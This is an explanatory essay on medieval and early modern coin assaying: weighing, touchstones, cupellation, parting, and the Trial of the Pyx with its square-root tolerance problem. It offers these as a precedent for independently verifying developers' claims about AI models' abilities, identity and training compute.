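# Coin assaying as a precedent for verifying claims about AI models

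## What a coin's stamp promised and what an AI model's label claims

Coin assaying is the measurement of how much gold or silver a coin contains. Mints, goldsmiths and moneychangers practised it across medieval and early modern Europe, because much of a coin's value lay in its metal and nobody could tell by looking how pure that metal was. In London in 1248, a jury of citizens and goldsmiths tested the crown's coins in public, and a yearly ceremony descended from such trials is still held. AI developers now ask for similar trust. They state what a model can do, which model they are selling and how much computation went into making it, and most people who rely on these statements cannot check them directly. The history of coinage has many examples of outsiders checking a maker's claims, and of people cheating.

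### Weight, fineness and the standard of 1275

The amount of silver in a coin depends on its weight and its fineness, the share of that weight that is pure silver. The rest, usually copper, was called the alloy, a word that now more often means the mixture. Two French coins of the 1260s show why a buyer needed both figures. *Technologies of money in the Middle Ages* (Volckart, 2018) describes the gros of Louis IX, which weighed 4.22 grams and held 4.11 grams of silver, and the denier, which weighed 1.11 grams and held 0.33. The gros was therefore about 974 parts silver in 1,000, and the denier about 297. Twelve deniers were worth one gros and contained nearly as much silver, but they weighed about three times as much.

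The English crown kept to one high standard for its pennies. In 1275 it required 11 ounces 2¼ pennyweight of fine silver in every 12-ounce Tower pound, the mint's unit of weight. An ounce was 20 pennyweight, so the silver made up 222¼ parts in 240, or about 926 per thousand. Modern sterling, at 925, is the same standard without the extra quarter pennyweight. According to Newton and the Mint's *Copy of letter offering the results of the trial of the pix*, the mint's 1702 contract required 11 ounces 2 pennyweight in the troy pound, which is exactly 925.

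The amount of silver in a penny depended on its weight as well as its fineness, and the crown set the weight by fixing how many pennies the mint could cut from a pound of metal. In 1279 the number was 243, from a Tower pound of 5,400 troy grains, according to *The Weight Standard of the English Coinage 1158-1279* (Allen, 2005). Each penny weighed about 22.2 grains, or 1.44 grams, of which 1.33 grams was silver. By 1702 the mint was cutting 62 shillings, or 744 pence, from the slightly heavier troy pound, and a penny's worth of silver coin weighed 7.7 grains. The penny had kept its name and nearly the same fineness but lost about two thirds of its metal, which a test of fineness alone would not have detected.

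### Who struck the coins

Kings rarely made their own coins. Volckart describes arrangements ranging from salaried officials under close control, through contractors who organised everything themselves, to entrepreneurs who decided monetary policy. Frankish gold coins from about 570 usually carry the name of the moneyer, the man who struck the coin, rather than the king's. This looks like a way to hold moneyers accountable, though Volckart doubts that anyone can say to whom they answered.

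In 1279 the mint master William Turnemire contracted with the English crown to run mints at London, Canterbury, Bristol and York at his own expense and deliver finished money to the king, who paid him seven pence for every pound of pennies. The crown's profit from coining was called seigniorage. Such contracts, later known as indentures, fixed the weight and fineness of the coins and the remedy, meaning the error the crown would tolerate.

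Some error was unavoidable with hand tools. According to one later record of the rules for Edward I's coinage, a pound weight of coins had to contain between 242 and 243 pennies, while a single penny could be about 6 per cent heavier or lighter than a pennyweight. A pound that contained too many pennies was therefore much stronger evidence against the mint master than one light penny.

Volckart argues that rulers contracted out minting partly because watching a mint was expensive. In the 1220s Canterbury alone struck over 3 million pennies a year, which he calculates as more than 1,000 an hour. A ruler could employ an assayer to check the coins, but it was harder to catch a mint official who understated output or inflated the cost of wages and metal.

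### Payment by count and by weight

Adam Smith described trade in unstamped metal in "Of the Origin and Use of Money", a chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) available online at AdamSmithWorks. Buyers and sellers had to weigh the metal, which required good scales, and assay it. Smith thought any conclusion about fineness was "extremely uncertain" unless the assayer melted part of the metal in a crucible. He thought the earliest stamps probably certified only fineness, because it was harder to determine than weight, and people went on weighing the pieces. Later stamps covered both faces and sometimes the edge, and were supposed to guarantee weight too, so people could accept coins by count, then called "by tale".

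One check at the mint, if people believed in it, replaced a great many checks in the market. This saved a lot of work because most payments were small. At the prices Volckart cites for the 1350s, 252 gallons of cider cost about 12½ shillings, so a penny bought a little over a gallon and a half. Nobody would pay a goldsmith to test a penny by melting part of it for a purchase that small. A buyer in Hamburg in 1487 who paid for a barrel of wheat in pennies had to count out almost 90 of them, which was tedious even without testing each one.

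People would pay for that convenience. The blog Moneyness, drawing on the historian John Munro, explains that coins usually traded for more than the raw silver they contained, a premium Munro calls the agio. In its example, a coin containing 1 gram of silver might buy 1.1 grams of bullion.

The same convenience made cheating profitable. If people accept a coin because of its stamp, an issuer can debase it by putting in less silver and keeping the difference, and a later holder can clip it by shaving metal from the edge and still spend it at full value. A patient holder could profit without altering any coins, because single pennies varied in weight by several per cent, and the heavy ones could be melted and the rest spent. Volckart argues that even merchants and moneychangers who noticed a debasement might still take the bad coins if they expected to pass them on to someone who knew less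 or had a weaker bargaining position.

Those who received money in bulk were less trusting. The English Exchequer, the crown's revenue office, distinguished payments *numero*, by simple count, from "blanched" payments, which it adjusted for the quality of the silver. The Pipe Roll Society's *blanched and numero* explains that by the thirteenth century strict control of the mints had made the penny's purity reliable, and the trouble was weight lost to wear and clipping. By then the adjustment had become a flat surcharge of a shilling in the pound, or 5 per cent. In one entry a blanched debt of £63 4s. 5d. becomes £66 7s. 8d. by count. Clerks were applying a correction for impurity by rote long after impurity had stopped being the main problem, although the Exchequer still assayed samples.

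Some rules combined payment by count with payment by weight. When Henry V collected a tax in 1421, his officials accepted a worn or clipped gold noble at its full 6s. 8d. if it was still worth at least 5s. 8d., or 85 per cent of its face value. If it was worth less, the payer made up the shortfall to 5s. 8d.

Scholars still dispute how often coins passed by count rather than by weight in ordinary trade. Rolnick, Weber and Velde find in *The Debasement Puzzle* that people valued medieval coins by weight at least some of the time, and that old and new coins circulated side by side after a debasement. If traders could tell that a debased coin held less silver, debasement should have given nobody an extra reason to bring silver to the mint, yet minting rose sharply after debasements. They reject the explanation that coins passed by count, and leave the puzzle unsolved. Volckart's point about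 unequal knowledge may explain part of it. The evidence does at least show that not everyone trusted the stamp. Whether a coin was weighed probably depended on the size of the payment and on who was receiving it.

### What a model is, and what an outsider can see

An AI chat model is a very long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. Large models have many billions of them. A computer converts the user's text into numbers, combines them with the parameters through a fixed series of multiplications and additions, and calculates a probability for each possible next fragment of text, called a token. It picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The parameter file doesn't list what the model can do, so people mostly find that out by running it.

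Training sets the parameters, which begin as random numbers. The developer's computers run the calculation on existing text, compare the predicted probabilities with the token that came next, and shift every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. They repeat this over trillions of tokens. Further training on example answers and scored tasks teaches the model to follow instructions. The developer ends up with a file of parameters and, if it kept good records, a training transcript: the order of the data, the code, the settings and saved intermediate versions of the model.

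FLOP stands for floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. Training compute is the total number of these operations performed during training. It is an amount, whereas chipmakers quote speeds, in FLOP per second. As a rule of thumb, common designs need six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would need 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

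The developer of a sealed model keeps the parameters on machines it controls, and customers send text and receive text back. An outsider can choose the questions, repeat them, time the replies and compare this month's answers with last month's, but can't see the parameters, the training transcript or any instructions the developer adds to each question. Some developers publish their parameters. Anyone can then run the model on their own machine and take a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, but the training transcript usually stays private.

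A medieval shopkeeper who doubted a penny could take it to any goldsmith in town without the mint knowing. Someone testing a sealed model is in a weaker position, because they have to send every question to the developer's own machines.

### Three claims on a model label

A model label is what a developer states about a model's identity, abilities and training. The figures below are invented, but the claims have the usual form.

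The first kind of claim is about ability. A developer might announce that its model solved 80 per cent of the 500 tasks in a programming evaluation. Someone else could try to reproduce this figure, as with a coin's fineness of 926, but it means much less by itself. The result depends on the choice of tasks, the rule for scoring answers and elicitation, which covers the prompts, tools, computing budget and extra training used to get the model's best performance. Two honest testers who differ on any of these can report different scores for the same model.

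The developer also states, or lets customers assume, that the model they reach under a certain name is the one that scored 80 per cent, but the parameters can change while the name stays the same. Coins had this problem of identity too, since a stamp also identified the issuer. Towards the end of the fourteenth century the Duke of Burgundy imitated the English gold noble. Volckart describes such copying as common practice, usually with a smaller amount of precious metal and a slightly altered design. An assay would reveal the missing gold but would not expose an imitator who used the full amount, because the gold content does not depend on who struck the coin.

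The claim about compute is different because it describes a past event that outsiders did not witness, such as a training run that a developer reports took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Some laws impose duties when a model's training compute exceeds a set amount, so a developer may have a motive to report a low figure. The nearest equivalent at a mint might be the amount of charcoal burned to make a batch of pennies, which nobody could determine by assaying the pennies.

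Several dozen researchers from AI companies, universities and policy institutes addressed the general problem in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a report that grew out of a 2019 workshop. They defined a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement for which evidence and arguments can help show how likely it is to be true. They did not require mathematical proof, and they accepted that some important claims cannot be verified at all. Their proposals included outside audits as an alternative to developers' self-assessment, trails of records from development and use, and much more precise measurement of computing power.

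Their definition is sensible, but it doesn't specify where the evidence must come from. A developer's own log of its training run is evidence and may well be accurate, but readers who rely on it must trust the developer to have kept it honestly. A coin assay met a stricter condition. A goldsmith with a furnace, a balance and silver of known fineness needed nothing from the mint except the coin, and could compare the result with a standard the crown had fixed in advance. To judge whether any claim on a model label can meet that condition, we first need to know what must be true of a claim, and of the thing it describes, for a stranger to test it without trusting the maker.

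## How assayers measured the metal in a coin

Assayers could weigh a coin, measure its density, rub it on a stone or separate its metals in a furnace. These tests differed in accuracy, in the damage they did, and in what could cause a false result.

### Weighing and density

Weighing was the quickest method. *The Dialogue concerning the Exchequer*, a manual written around 1180 by Richard son of Nigel, a senior Exchequer official, describes how the English Exchequer weighed coins by the pound. A teller mixed the whole heap of money to spread the heavy and light coins through it. A chamberlain then put a pound weight in one pan of a balance and coins in the other until the two were level. A pound by count was 240 pennies, and the officials refused the money if it took more than 246 to balance the weight, so they accepted coins about 2½ per cent light.

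Weighing doesn't damage a coin and is very accurate with a good balance, but it doesn't show how much of the coin is copper. Richard says the Exchequer took some time to act on this. It first asked sheriffs, the officers who collected the king's revenue in each county, for an extra sixpence in the pound, and later for the full weight. Then Roger, the bishop of Salisbury, noticed that a sheriff could pay the right number of coins at the right weight even if they were partly copper, so the Exchequer began testing coins by fire.

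Density depends on the coin's volume as well as its weight. To measure it, the assayer weighs the coin in air, weighs it again hanging in water, and divides the weight in air by the difference. According to legend, Archimedes worked out the principle when a king of Syracuse suspected a goldsmith of adulterating a crown. A cubic centimetre of gold weighs 19.3 grams, silver 10.5 and copper 9.0, so a density test detects copper fairly well in gold but badly in silver. An English penny made to the standard of 1275 had a volume of about 139 cubic millimetres. A penny of the same weight with only 800 parts of silver in 1,000 would have had a volume of 142. An air bubble less than 2 millimetres across, clinging to the standard penny in the water, would make its measured density match that of the debased one.

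In 1992, Meredith Mercer of the Gemological Institute of America compared four ways of testing gold on ten alloys of known composition and rated density the least suitable. Mercer expected a 14-carat yellow alloy to have a density of about 14.9 grams per cubic centimetre, but it measured 13.0. The expected figure was wrong because Mercer multiplied each metal's share of the weight by its density and added the results, which works only for shares of the volume. An alloy of 583 parts gold and 417 parts copper by weight should have a density of 13.0, the same as the measured value.

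Density has a weakness as a test, because a single number cannot determine both how much precious metal a coin contains and what it is alloyed with. A gold coin with a density of 15.0 could be about 750 parts per thousand gold if the rest is copper, or about 660 if the rest is silver. A forger can exploit this by silvering a core of roughly two parts lead to one part copper, which has nearly the density of sterling silver and so would pass the density test.

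### The touchstone

A touchstone is a piece of fine-grained black stone, often basalt. The assayer rubs the coin across it to leave a streak of metal, then makes streaks on either side with touch needles, which are strips of metal of known fineness. People were comparing the colours of streaks by about 600 BC, and Mercer dates the use of acid to the fourteenth century. Nitric acid corrodes the copper and silver in a streak much faster than the gold, so a drop drawn across all the streaks discolours those with less gold more. If the coin's streak reacts more than the 18-carat needle's and less than the 14-carat needle's, the coin's fineness is between 583 and 750. Needles at closer intervals narrow the range. The acid is less useful for silver coins because it attacks both silver and copper.

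The test takes a minute or so and removes a faint smear of metal from the coin. Mercer quotes an accuracy of 10 to 20 parts per thousand, or about 5 for an experienced tester with finely graded needles. Isaac Newton, who was master of the Mint when he drafted *Of the assaying of Gold & Silver, the making of indented Triall-pieces*, thought the touch easy and worth using as a cross-check, but "not to be depended upon alone".

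The result also depends on the person looking, and two of Mercer's findings suggest that testers tend to find what they expect. Mercer had four skilled operators at Goldsmiths' Hall in London test nine of the alloys, and they almost unanimously reported the two 10-carat ones as 9 carat, an error of about 42 parts per thousand. British jewellers used a lot of 9-carat gold and hardly any 10-carat. Mercer had much less experience but generally got closer to the true figures, probably because it was hard to keep the tester from knowing which alloy was which.

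### Coins that were better on the outside

A touchstone samples only the outside of a coin, which could mislead. The Treasury official William Lowndes, in *A Report Containing an Essay for the Amendment of the Silver Coins* (1695), found old records of foreign money that merchants had smuggled into England under Edward I. Some of it was copper whitened to look like English silver, and some was plated. Lowndes proposed that officials cut the suspicious coins of his own day with shears in front of their owners and judge the exposed metal by its grain or with a touchstone. If a coin was bad, the owner would get the pieces back, since they could no longer be used to cheat anyone.

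Honest manufacture can produce the same effect. When a mint worker heats a blank of silver and copper in air, the copper at the surface turns to oxide and the silver does not. An acid bath dissolves the oxide and leaves a skin much richer in silver than the metal below. Long burial can do something similar, because copper corrodes first. This surface enrichment can hide a great deal of copper. Suppose a coin is 1 millimetre thick, with a skin on each face 0.02 millimetres deep that is 950 parts silver in 1,000, and the metal between is half silver. A test of the skin gives 950, but the whole coin is about 518, ignoring the edge and the small difference in density.

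Modern instruments can still miss what lies beneath a coin's surface. An X-ray fluorescence machine fires X-rays at the metal and identifies its elements from the X-rays they emit, but these can escape only from the top few thousandths of a millimetre. Mercer used this method to measure eight out of ten alloys to within 3 parts per thousand, but all ten were flat, uniform and unplated, unlike most old coins.

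Melting avoids this problem by mixing the surface metal with the core. But the assayer has to melt the whole coin or a piece cut right through it, because scrapings from the face would be as misleading as a streak on a touchstone.

### How lead takes the copper out of silver

Once the metal is molten, the assayer has to separate the silver from everything else, usually by cupellation. The Sheffield Assay Office's *From the Bible to State of the Art* (2019) dates the earliest evidence of cupellation to around 3000 BC in Asia Minor, where people used it to extract precious metal from ore.

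The assayer weighs a piece of the coin, wraps it in lead and sets it on a cupel, a shallow cup traditionally made of bone ash, in a furnace that lets in air. The lead melts and dissolves the piece of coin. Oxygen turns the lead at the surface into lead oxide, which is liquid at that heat and soaks into the porous cup. The copper oxidises too. Copper oxide would form a solid crust by itself, but it dissolves in the liquid lead oxide and soaks into the cup with it. Silver does not stay combined with oxygen at these temperatures, so it remains a molten metal and sits on the bone ash in a rounded drop instead of soaking in. When the last of the lead has gone, the drop suddenly brightens, and the assayer lets it cool, cleans it and weighs it.

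The metal removed from the sample during cupellation stains the cupel. According to *Cupellation & Silver Assaying*, from the trade site 911 Metallurgist, a little copper tints the cupel green and a lot turns it greenish grey or almost black, while a dark green, corroded cupel may indicate iron.

Several things can spoil the result. If the assayer stops too early, lead and copper remain in the bead and the measured silver content is too high. If the furnace is too hot or the assay runs too long, some silver soaks into the cupel or escapes as vapour, and the measurement is too low. Molten silver also absorbs oxygen and releases it on setting, sometimes violently enough to throw off drops of metal. Newton therefore wanted the silver to cool slowly so that it would not "spring". Any gold in the coin stays in the bead and is counted as silver unless the assayer separates it. The lead used in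 the assay may also contain silver, which ends up in the bead and raises the measurement.

### The Exchequer's assay, step by step

Richard son of Nigel describes an assay in which the king and the sheriff could each lose from a bad result. It applied to the "farm", the fixed yearly sum that a sheriff owed for the crown's estates in his county. Officials took 44 shillings, or 528 pennies, from the mixed heap of coins and put them in a container under the sheriff's seal. A knight called the silverer carried it to the upper Exchequer, where the barons sat, and poured the coins out in front of everyone. He mixed them again, checked them against the pound weight and counted out 20 shillings for melting. The other 24 went back in the container.

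The silverer and the sheriff then went to the furnace with two other sheriffs, whom the president of the Exchequer had picked as witnesses. They counted the 240 pennies again in front of the melter, who then counted them himself. He melted them in a vessel of hot ash. Richard mentions adding lead, which shows that this was cupellation. According to the Latin text, which Lowndes printed at the end of his report, the melter must not stop too early, which would make the king lose money, or overheat the silver and consume it, which would make the sheriff lose money. Asked how anyone could tell when the silver was done, Richard admits he doesn't really know. He has heard that a small black cloud hovers over the liquid until it is ready, and that tiny grains then rise from the bottom and dissolve.

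When he returned to the barons, the silverer put the refined silver in one pan of the scale and the pound weight in the other, then added pennies from the box to the silver until the pans balanced. The number of pennies he added was the loss from burning the pound, and a clerk recorded it with the name of the county, such as Yorkshire. The Exchequer then applied this loss to every pound the sheriff had brought. If the test pound lost 12 pence out of 240, a payment of £100 counted as £95.

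If the sheriff objected that the fire or the lead had taken too much silver, or the melter admitted that something had gone wrong, they repeated the test with 20 of the 24 shillings in the box. The officials had set aside 44 shillings to allow for this. The sheriff paid the melter twopence for the first test and nothing for any repeat, so the melter had no reason to botch a test.

The loss reflected the coins' weight as well as their fineness, because the silverer counted out 240 pennies whatever they weighed, so clipped coins increased it too. That suited the king, who wanted to know how much silver he had received. Richard agreed with those who thought money unlawful if the pound lost more than 6 pence, although he says hardly anyone still enforced the rule. That limit is hard to reconcile with pennies of the 1275 standard, in which copper made up about 18 pence in the pound. Either the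 pennies of Richard's day were purer than that, or the melter usually left a good deal of copper in the silver. Lowndes thought the old method differed "little or nothing" from the one in use in 1695, which is true of the steps, though the results may have differed.

### One silver assay in numbers

Suppose an assayer cuts a piece weighing 500 milligrams from a silver coin and cupels it with 3 grams of lead. The bead weighs 459.0 milligrams. Dividing 459 by 500 gives 0.918, a fineness of 918.

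This is slightly too low, because the cupel has absorbed some silver. To measure the loss, the assayer runs a check sample beside the first in the same furnace, using 462.5 milligrams of pure silver, 37.5 of copper and the same amount of lead as in the first. If 460.0 milligrams of silver come back, the process has lost 2.5. Adding that to the weight of the first bead gives 461.5 milligrams, or a corrected fineness of 923.

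The check also allows for silver in the lead. The Sheffield Assay Office reports that Roman refiners could get the silver in lead down to 0.01 per cent. Three grams of such lead would add 0.3 milligrams to the bead, or 0.6 parts per thousand to the result. Lead with ten times as much silver would add 6 parts per thousand, enough to pass a coin that ought to fail.

English assayers reported silver in ounces and pennyweights to the 12-ounce pound, whatever the size of the piece they tested. A fineness of 923 parts per thousand is 11 ounces 1½ pennyweight, half a pennyweight below the legal standard of 11 ounces 2 pennyweight. Newton wrote that errors in assaying silver seldom exceeded half a pennyweight, or about 2.1 parts per thousand of a 240-pennyweight pound. The coin's shortfall was within that error, so nobody could fairly say from this one assay that it was below standard.

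Newton's remedy was to repeat the assay on the same piece and average the results if they were close. He thought this would bring the error below a quarter of a pennyweight, or about 1 part per thousand. This mattered because a mint master who could keep coins half a pennyweight under the standard without anyone noticing would save nearly 21 pounds of silver on every 10,000 pounds of coin.

### Parting gold from silver

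Cupellation alone can't isolate the gold in a coin, because any silver in the alloy stays with the gold. In a step called parting, the assayer removes the silver with nitric acid, which dissolves silver but not gold.

The assayer has to begin by adding more silver, a step known as inquartation. The proportion matters because gold shields the silver from the acid if the alloy is mostly gold, but falls to powder if there is very little of it, and the assayer may then lose some. The Sheffield Assay Office adds two to three times as much silver as the gold it expects to find, which brings the gold down to roughly a quarter of the mixture. For a 250-milligram sample of 22-carat gold, which contains about 229 milligrams of gold, that might mean adding 573 milligrams of silver.

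The sample goes into the furnace with its silver and lead. *The Hallmarking Process*, by the Goldsmiths' Company Assay Office, gives 20 minutes at 1,100°C. The bead that comes out holds only gold and silver, about 802 milligrams in this example. Sheffield's assayers roll it to a quarter of a millimetre thick so that acid can reach the inside, soften it by heating, curl it up and put it through nitric acid at two strengths. A small, fragile roll of gold remains. If it weighs 229.2 milligrams, the fineness is 229.2 divided by 250, or 917 parts per thousand. Platinum and related metals can also remain in the bead after the furnace, and the assayers sometimes have to treat it further to remove them.

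Newton put the usual limit of error for gold at a quarter of a grain. This grain was a unit of purity, unrelated to the grain used for weighing coins. Pure gold was 24 carats and each carat had four grains, so a quarter of a grain was 1 part in 384, or about 2.6 parts per thousand. Averaging two or more assays that agreed reduced the error to less than half of that. Both modern offices claim about 1 part per thousand. A careful assayer three centuries ago was therefore several times more accurate than the touchstone, which was usually off by 10 to 20 parts per thousand, and not very far behind a modern laboratory.

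London's assayers now prefer to use X-rays on finished articles where possible. When they take a sample of silver, they dissolve it in nitric acid and measure how much salt solution it takes to turn all the silver into silver chloride. *Assaying of Gold Jewellery* (Corti, 2001) found that fire assay was still the reference for judging every other method of assaying gold.

### What "fine gold" meant

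The acid never removed quite all the silver. Newton knew this and described how a refiner could purify the gold further by washing it in acid, grinding it as fine as a painter's pigment, and washing it again for longer in stronger acid. The result would be purer than the gold assayers called 24 carats. Most goldsmiths, he wrote, did not know this was possible. Assayers were so used to gold slightly short of 24 carats that they would not report anything better, even when their own tests showed it.

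A legal standard of 22 carats needed further definition, and Newton found it in the assay itself. Gold was legally "fine gold" if it lost no weight in the ordinary assay, and standard gold was 22 parts in 24 by the same test. The law, as he put it, "means by the Assay". He therefore insisted on exactly two "waters", or acid baths, the second stronger than the first. Both had to work for the usual time at the usual heat, and the assayer had to hammer the metal to the usual thinness.

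Suppose two baths leave 2 parts of silver in every 1,000 of the finished gold. A coin with 915 parts of true gold will then test at 917, which is 22 carats, so the mint master has met his contract. An assayer who removes all the silver with a third bath will report 915. That figure is more accurate, but it would be unfair to hold the mint master to it, because nobody had measured the standard with a third bath.

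A uniform procedure also let two strangers compare their results. Small differences in practice can still shift an assay, and Sheffield's list of them includes the amount of lead, the type of cupel and its position in the furnace. Modern assayers put at least two samples of 99.99 per cent pure gold through the same process with every batch to see whether that day's results are too high or too low. Newton's assayers had to rely more on everybody following the same procedure, and on trial plates, which were themselves difficult to make.

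### Why the assayer did not need the mint

The mint took no part in the assay. A coin's fineness depended only on the metal in it, so the assayer did not need to know who had struck the coin, when, or what they had put in the melting pot.

Fineness was also fairly simple to measure. The fire and acid left only the precious metal, which the assayer could then weigh. A touchstone shows only how closely two streaks resemble each other, which is one reason the operators at Goldsmiths' Hall could agree with each other and still be wrong. Expectations can bias a furnace assay too, as Newton's complaint about gold reports shows, but anyone who doubted the report could weigh the bead again. If a coin was large enough, two goldsmiths in different towns could each assay half and compare their results.

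A coin's metal could not behave differently because someone was testing it. Silver melts at the same temperature whoever heats it, and a mint master could not make a coin that was 925 fine on the day of the assay and 900 afterwards. He could enrich the surface or use a core of the right density, but these tricks worked only on tests that left the coin whole. To get past a competent fire assay, he had to put in the silver, bribe the assayer, or make sure that the assayer got a better coin than the public did.

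The last of these was a serious possibility because a fire assay uses up the coins it tests, so checking a whole payment would leave nothing to spend. The Exchequer burned 240 pennies and applied the result to a payment that might contain 24,000. The accuracy of that result for the whole payment depended a good deal on how the teller had mixed the heap and who had picked out the 44 shillings.

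## How the Trial of the Pyx judged a mint from a sample

Since a fire assay uses up the coin and a mint could strike 3 million pennies a year, nobody could assay them all, or even weigh each one. The English crown therefore held the Trial of the Pyx, in which a sworn jury tested a small sample and the mint master answered for the result. The pyx was the box that held the sample.

Accounts of the trial's age differ. The historian of statistics Stephen Stigler (1996), in *Statistics and the Question of Standards*, dates the system to as early as 1150. The oldest public trial on record took place in London in 1248, and the Royal Mint Museum traces the Trial of the Pyx to at least 1282. That year, Edward I ordered the barons of the Exchequer to assay the coinage the way the King's Council usually did, so the practice was already familiar.

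### One penny from every ten pounds

A set of rules probably written in May 1279 made the mint master liable for coins that fell short. He had to put one coin in the box for every ten pounds of silver he minted. At 243 pennies to the pound, that was one coin in 2,430. A mint striking 3 million pennies a year would have set aside about 1,230.

The box had two keys. The master kept one and the warden, who looked after the crown's interests at the mint, kept the other, so the master could not open the box alone and replace a poor penny with a good one. Four times a year the king's assayer took the box to the Exchequer for the trial.

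The keys did not control which pennies went in, so a master who picked one good penny from each ten pounds could have made the rest as poor as he liked. Stigler quotes a description from 1280 of how officials drew coins from a heap on a table. The master and an official called the Changer turned the coins over and mixed them by hand. The Changer then took handfuls from the middle, moving round nine or ten times in one direction or the other, until he had six pounds, or roughly 1,450 pennies.

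Stigler is convinced that such suspicious parties would have accepted only a sample they saw as essentially random. The procedure made it hard to favour particular coins, though it was not fully random, since a practised person might recognise a thick penny by touch.

Even a fair sample describes only the output as a whole. Suppose one penny in 100 is plain copper and the rest are 925 fine. A random sample of 300 pennies will contain about three copper ones, and if the jury melts all 300 together, the metal will test at roughly 916 fine. The jury will know that the coins contain too little silver on average, but not whether every penny is slightly poor or a few are worthless.

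By the early eighteenth century the Mint was taking two coins from every 15 pounds by weight of gold money and two from every 60 pounds of silver. The Mint's own officers assayed one coin of each pair before the money left the building, and the other went into the pyx. A pound of gold made 44½ guineas, so the pyx received about one guinea in 670.

### What the jury reported

Newton described the trial in a memorial of about 1701, which the Newton Project published in 2017 as *Three holograph drafts of MINT00165 (Mint 19/1/307-8)*. The jurors, by custom 24 members of the Goldsmiths' Company, took an oath before the king's council. They weighed and assayed the coins in front of the Mint's master, warden and comptroller. They compared the metal with a trial plate, a piece of gold or silver of certified fineness.

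Newton called this a jury "of enquiry not of judgment". Its members reported the weight and fineness they had found, without hearing witnesses or debating the master's guilt. The indenture determined what happened next. If the coins were below standard but within the remedy, the warden and comptroller recorded the shortfall, and the master owed the king a proportional sum. If they were better than standard, the king reduced the master's debt. After settling the account, the master received a formal discharge, and nobody could pursue him further over those coins. If the coins fell outside the remedy, he had to pay whatever the king demanded. Stigler mentions early documents that put the master at risk "in life and limb".

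The master owed the king for even small shortfalls. If he delivered 10,000 pounds of silver coin, all one part in 1,000 short, he would owe the king for 10 pounds of silver. If the officials collected this debt, he gained nothing by working slightly below standard, and the remedy protected him only from punishment for honest errors.

Newton also insisted that the trial was not a prosecution, because the master had agreed to it in his contract. The master had agreed on condition that the jury made its assays in his presence, so Newton thought a private test by the goldsmiths could not bind him. Newton wanted the jurors to repeat their assays until the Mint's officers were also satisfied. He had an interest in this as the master whose coins they would be testing, but repeating an assay was also the best way to find an error.

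### The remedy and the square root

Mints needed a remedy, or permitted deviation from the standard weight, that limited both light and heavy coins. People who received light coins got less metal than they were owed, and merchants picked out heavy ones to melt. Officials weighed coins in batches, for example 100 at a time, which saved work and improved accuracy because the total contained one weighing error instead of 100.

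They then had to decide how far a batch could differ from its proper weight. According to Stigler, they multiplied the allowance for a single coin by the number of coins. This was far too generous, because in a large batch the heavy coins largely cancel out the light ones.

The typical error in one coin's weight, *s*, is the standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared error. For two coins with errors *a* and *b*, the square of the total error is *a*² + *b*² + 2*ab*. If the errors are independent, the last term averages out to zero, so the average square is 2*s*² and the typical error in the total is √2 × *s*, or about 1.4*s*. By the same argument, the typical error in the total for *n* coins is *s*√*n*, so for 100 coins it is 10*s*, not 100*s*.

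If the indenture allows each coin to be 2*s* too light, and this allowance is multiplied by 100 for a batch of 100 coins, the batch may be 200*s* too light, though chance accounts for only about 10*s*. A dishonest master can then make his coins 1.7*s* too light on average. His batch will be about 170*s* short, which leaves 30*s* to spare, or three times the typical error for a batch. If the errors follow a bell curve, he will pass about 99.9 per cent of the time.

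A correct allowance would multiply 2*s* by the square root of 100, which gives 20*s*. The same master would be 150*s* over that limit, or 15 times the typical error, so he would practically never pass. The table gives the chance of passing for several degrees of cheating, counting only failures for light weight.

| Average shortfall per coin | Passes if the limit is 200*s* | Passes if the limit is 20*s* |
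|---|---|---|
| none | practically always | 97.7% |
| 0.1*s* | practically always | 84% |
| 0.2*s* | practically always | 50% |
| 0.4*s* | practically always | 2.3% |
| 1.7*s* | 99.9% | practically never |
| 2.0*s* | 50% | practically never |

Under the stricter limit, an honest master would fail about one trial in 44 through bad luck. If failure might ruin him, the crown could reasonably choose 30*s*, which an honest master would fail about once in 740 trials. A master who shorted each coin by 0.2*s* would then pass 84 per cent of the time, but he would steal less than an eighth as much as the master who took 1.7*s* per coin.

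Under the multiplied allowance, a larger sample helped a master who cheated, although its more precise measure of the average coin should have helped the crown. If the jury weighed only one coin, a master who made his coins 1.7*s* light would fail 38 per cent of the time. If it weighed 10,000 together, he could make them 1.97*s* light and still pass 99.9 per cent of the time. The limit stayed at 2*s* per coin, but chance variations in weight mostly averaged out in the larger batch, so they were less likely to push him over the limit.

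Stigler does not blame the officials for their arithmetic, since nobody knew the square-root rule until Abraham De Moivre found it in 1731 for the binomial distribution, which describes counts such as the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. The rule also requires independent errors. That assumption is reasonable for the weights of pennies cut by hand, but much less so for their fineness, because all the coins from one melting pot share its error. If 100 coins come from ten pots, the pots' errors cancel only as much as ten independent errors would, even if the jury tests every coin.

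At least one set of English rules doesn't fit Stigler's account. In the later record of Edward I's coinage, a single penny could vary by about 6 per cent, but a pound weight had to contain between 242 and 243 pennies. Multiplying the tolerance for one penny by the number of pennies would have let the pound vary by 6 per cent too, or nearly 15 pennies. The square-root rule gives 6 per cent divided by √243, which is about 0.4 per cent, or one penny. So the recorded range is at least as strict as modern statisticians would recommend. Perhaps mint workers had noticed from experience that pounds of pennies varied proportionally much less than single pennies did. The record may describe the work at the mint and not the limits used at the trial, but it suggests that some officials had a better rule available than multiplication.

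### Tickling the tolerance

Stigler says a "limited amount of evidence" suggests masters gradually learned how far they could safely short their coins. English witnesses accused the French of doing this, and Stigler suspects the French thought the same of the English.

Gandal and Sussman (1997), in *Asymmetric information and commodity money*, describe a similar problem with fineness in France, which their subtitle calls "tickling the tolerance". The French crown fined private mint masters whose coins fell below the standard, but it measured fineness in a way that favoured them. Gandal and Sussman show that this encouraged the masters to make low-quality coins, and that the crown earned rents from the arrangement, or income beyond what it needed to provide the service.

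Under the English rules, a king could profit from poor coins made by someone else. Suppose a master makes 10,000 pounds of coin that is 2 parts in 1,000 short of silver, which is within the remedy. He owes the king for the missing 20 pounds. The people who accepted the coins at full value get nothing, so the king gains what they lost. A ruler who collects such debts or fines has a reason to punish gross fraud, which would ruin the coinage's reputation, but much less reason to want every coin up to standard.

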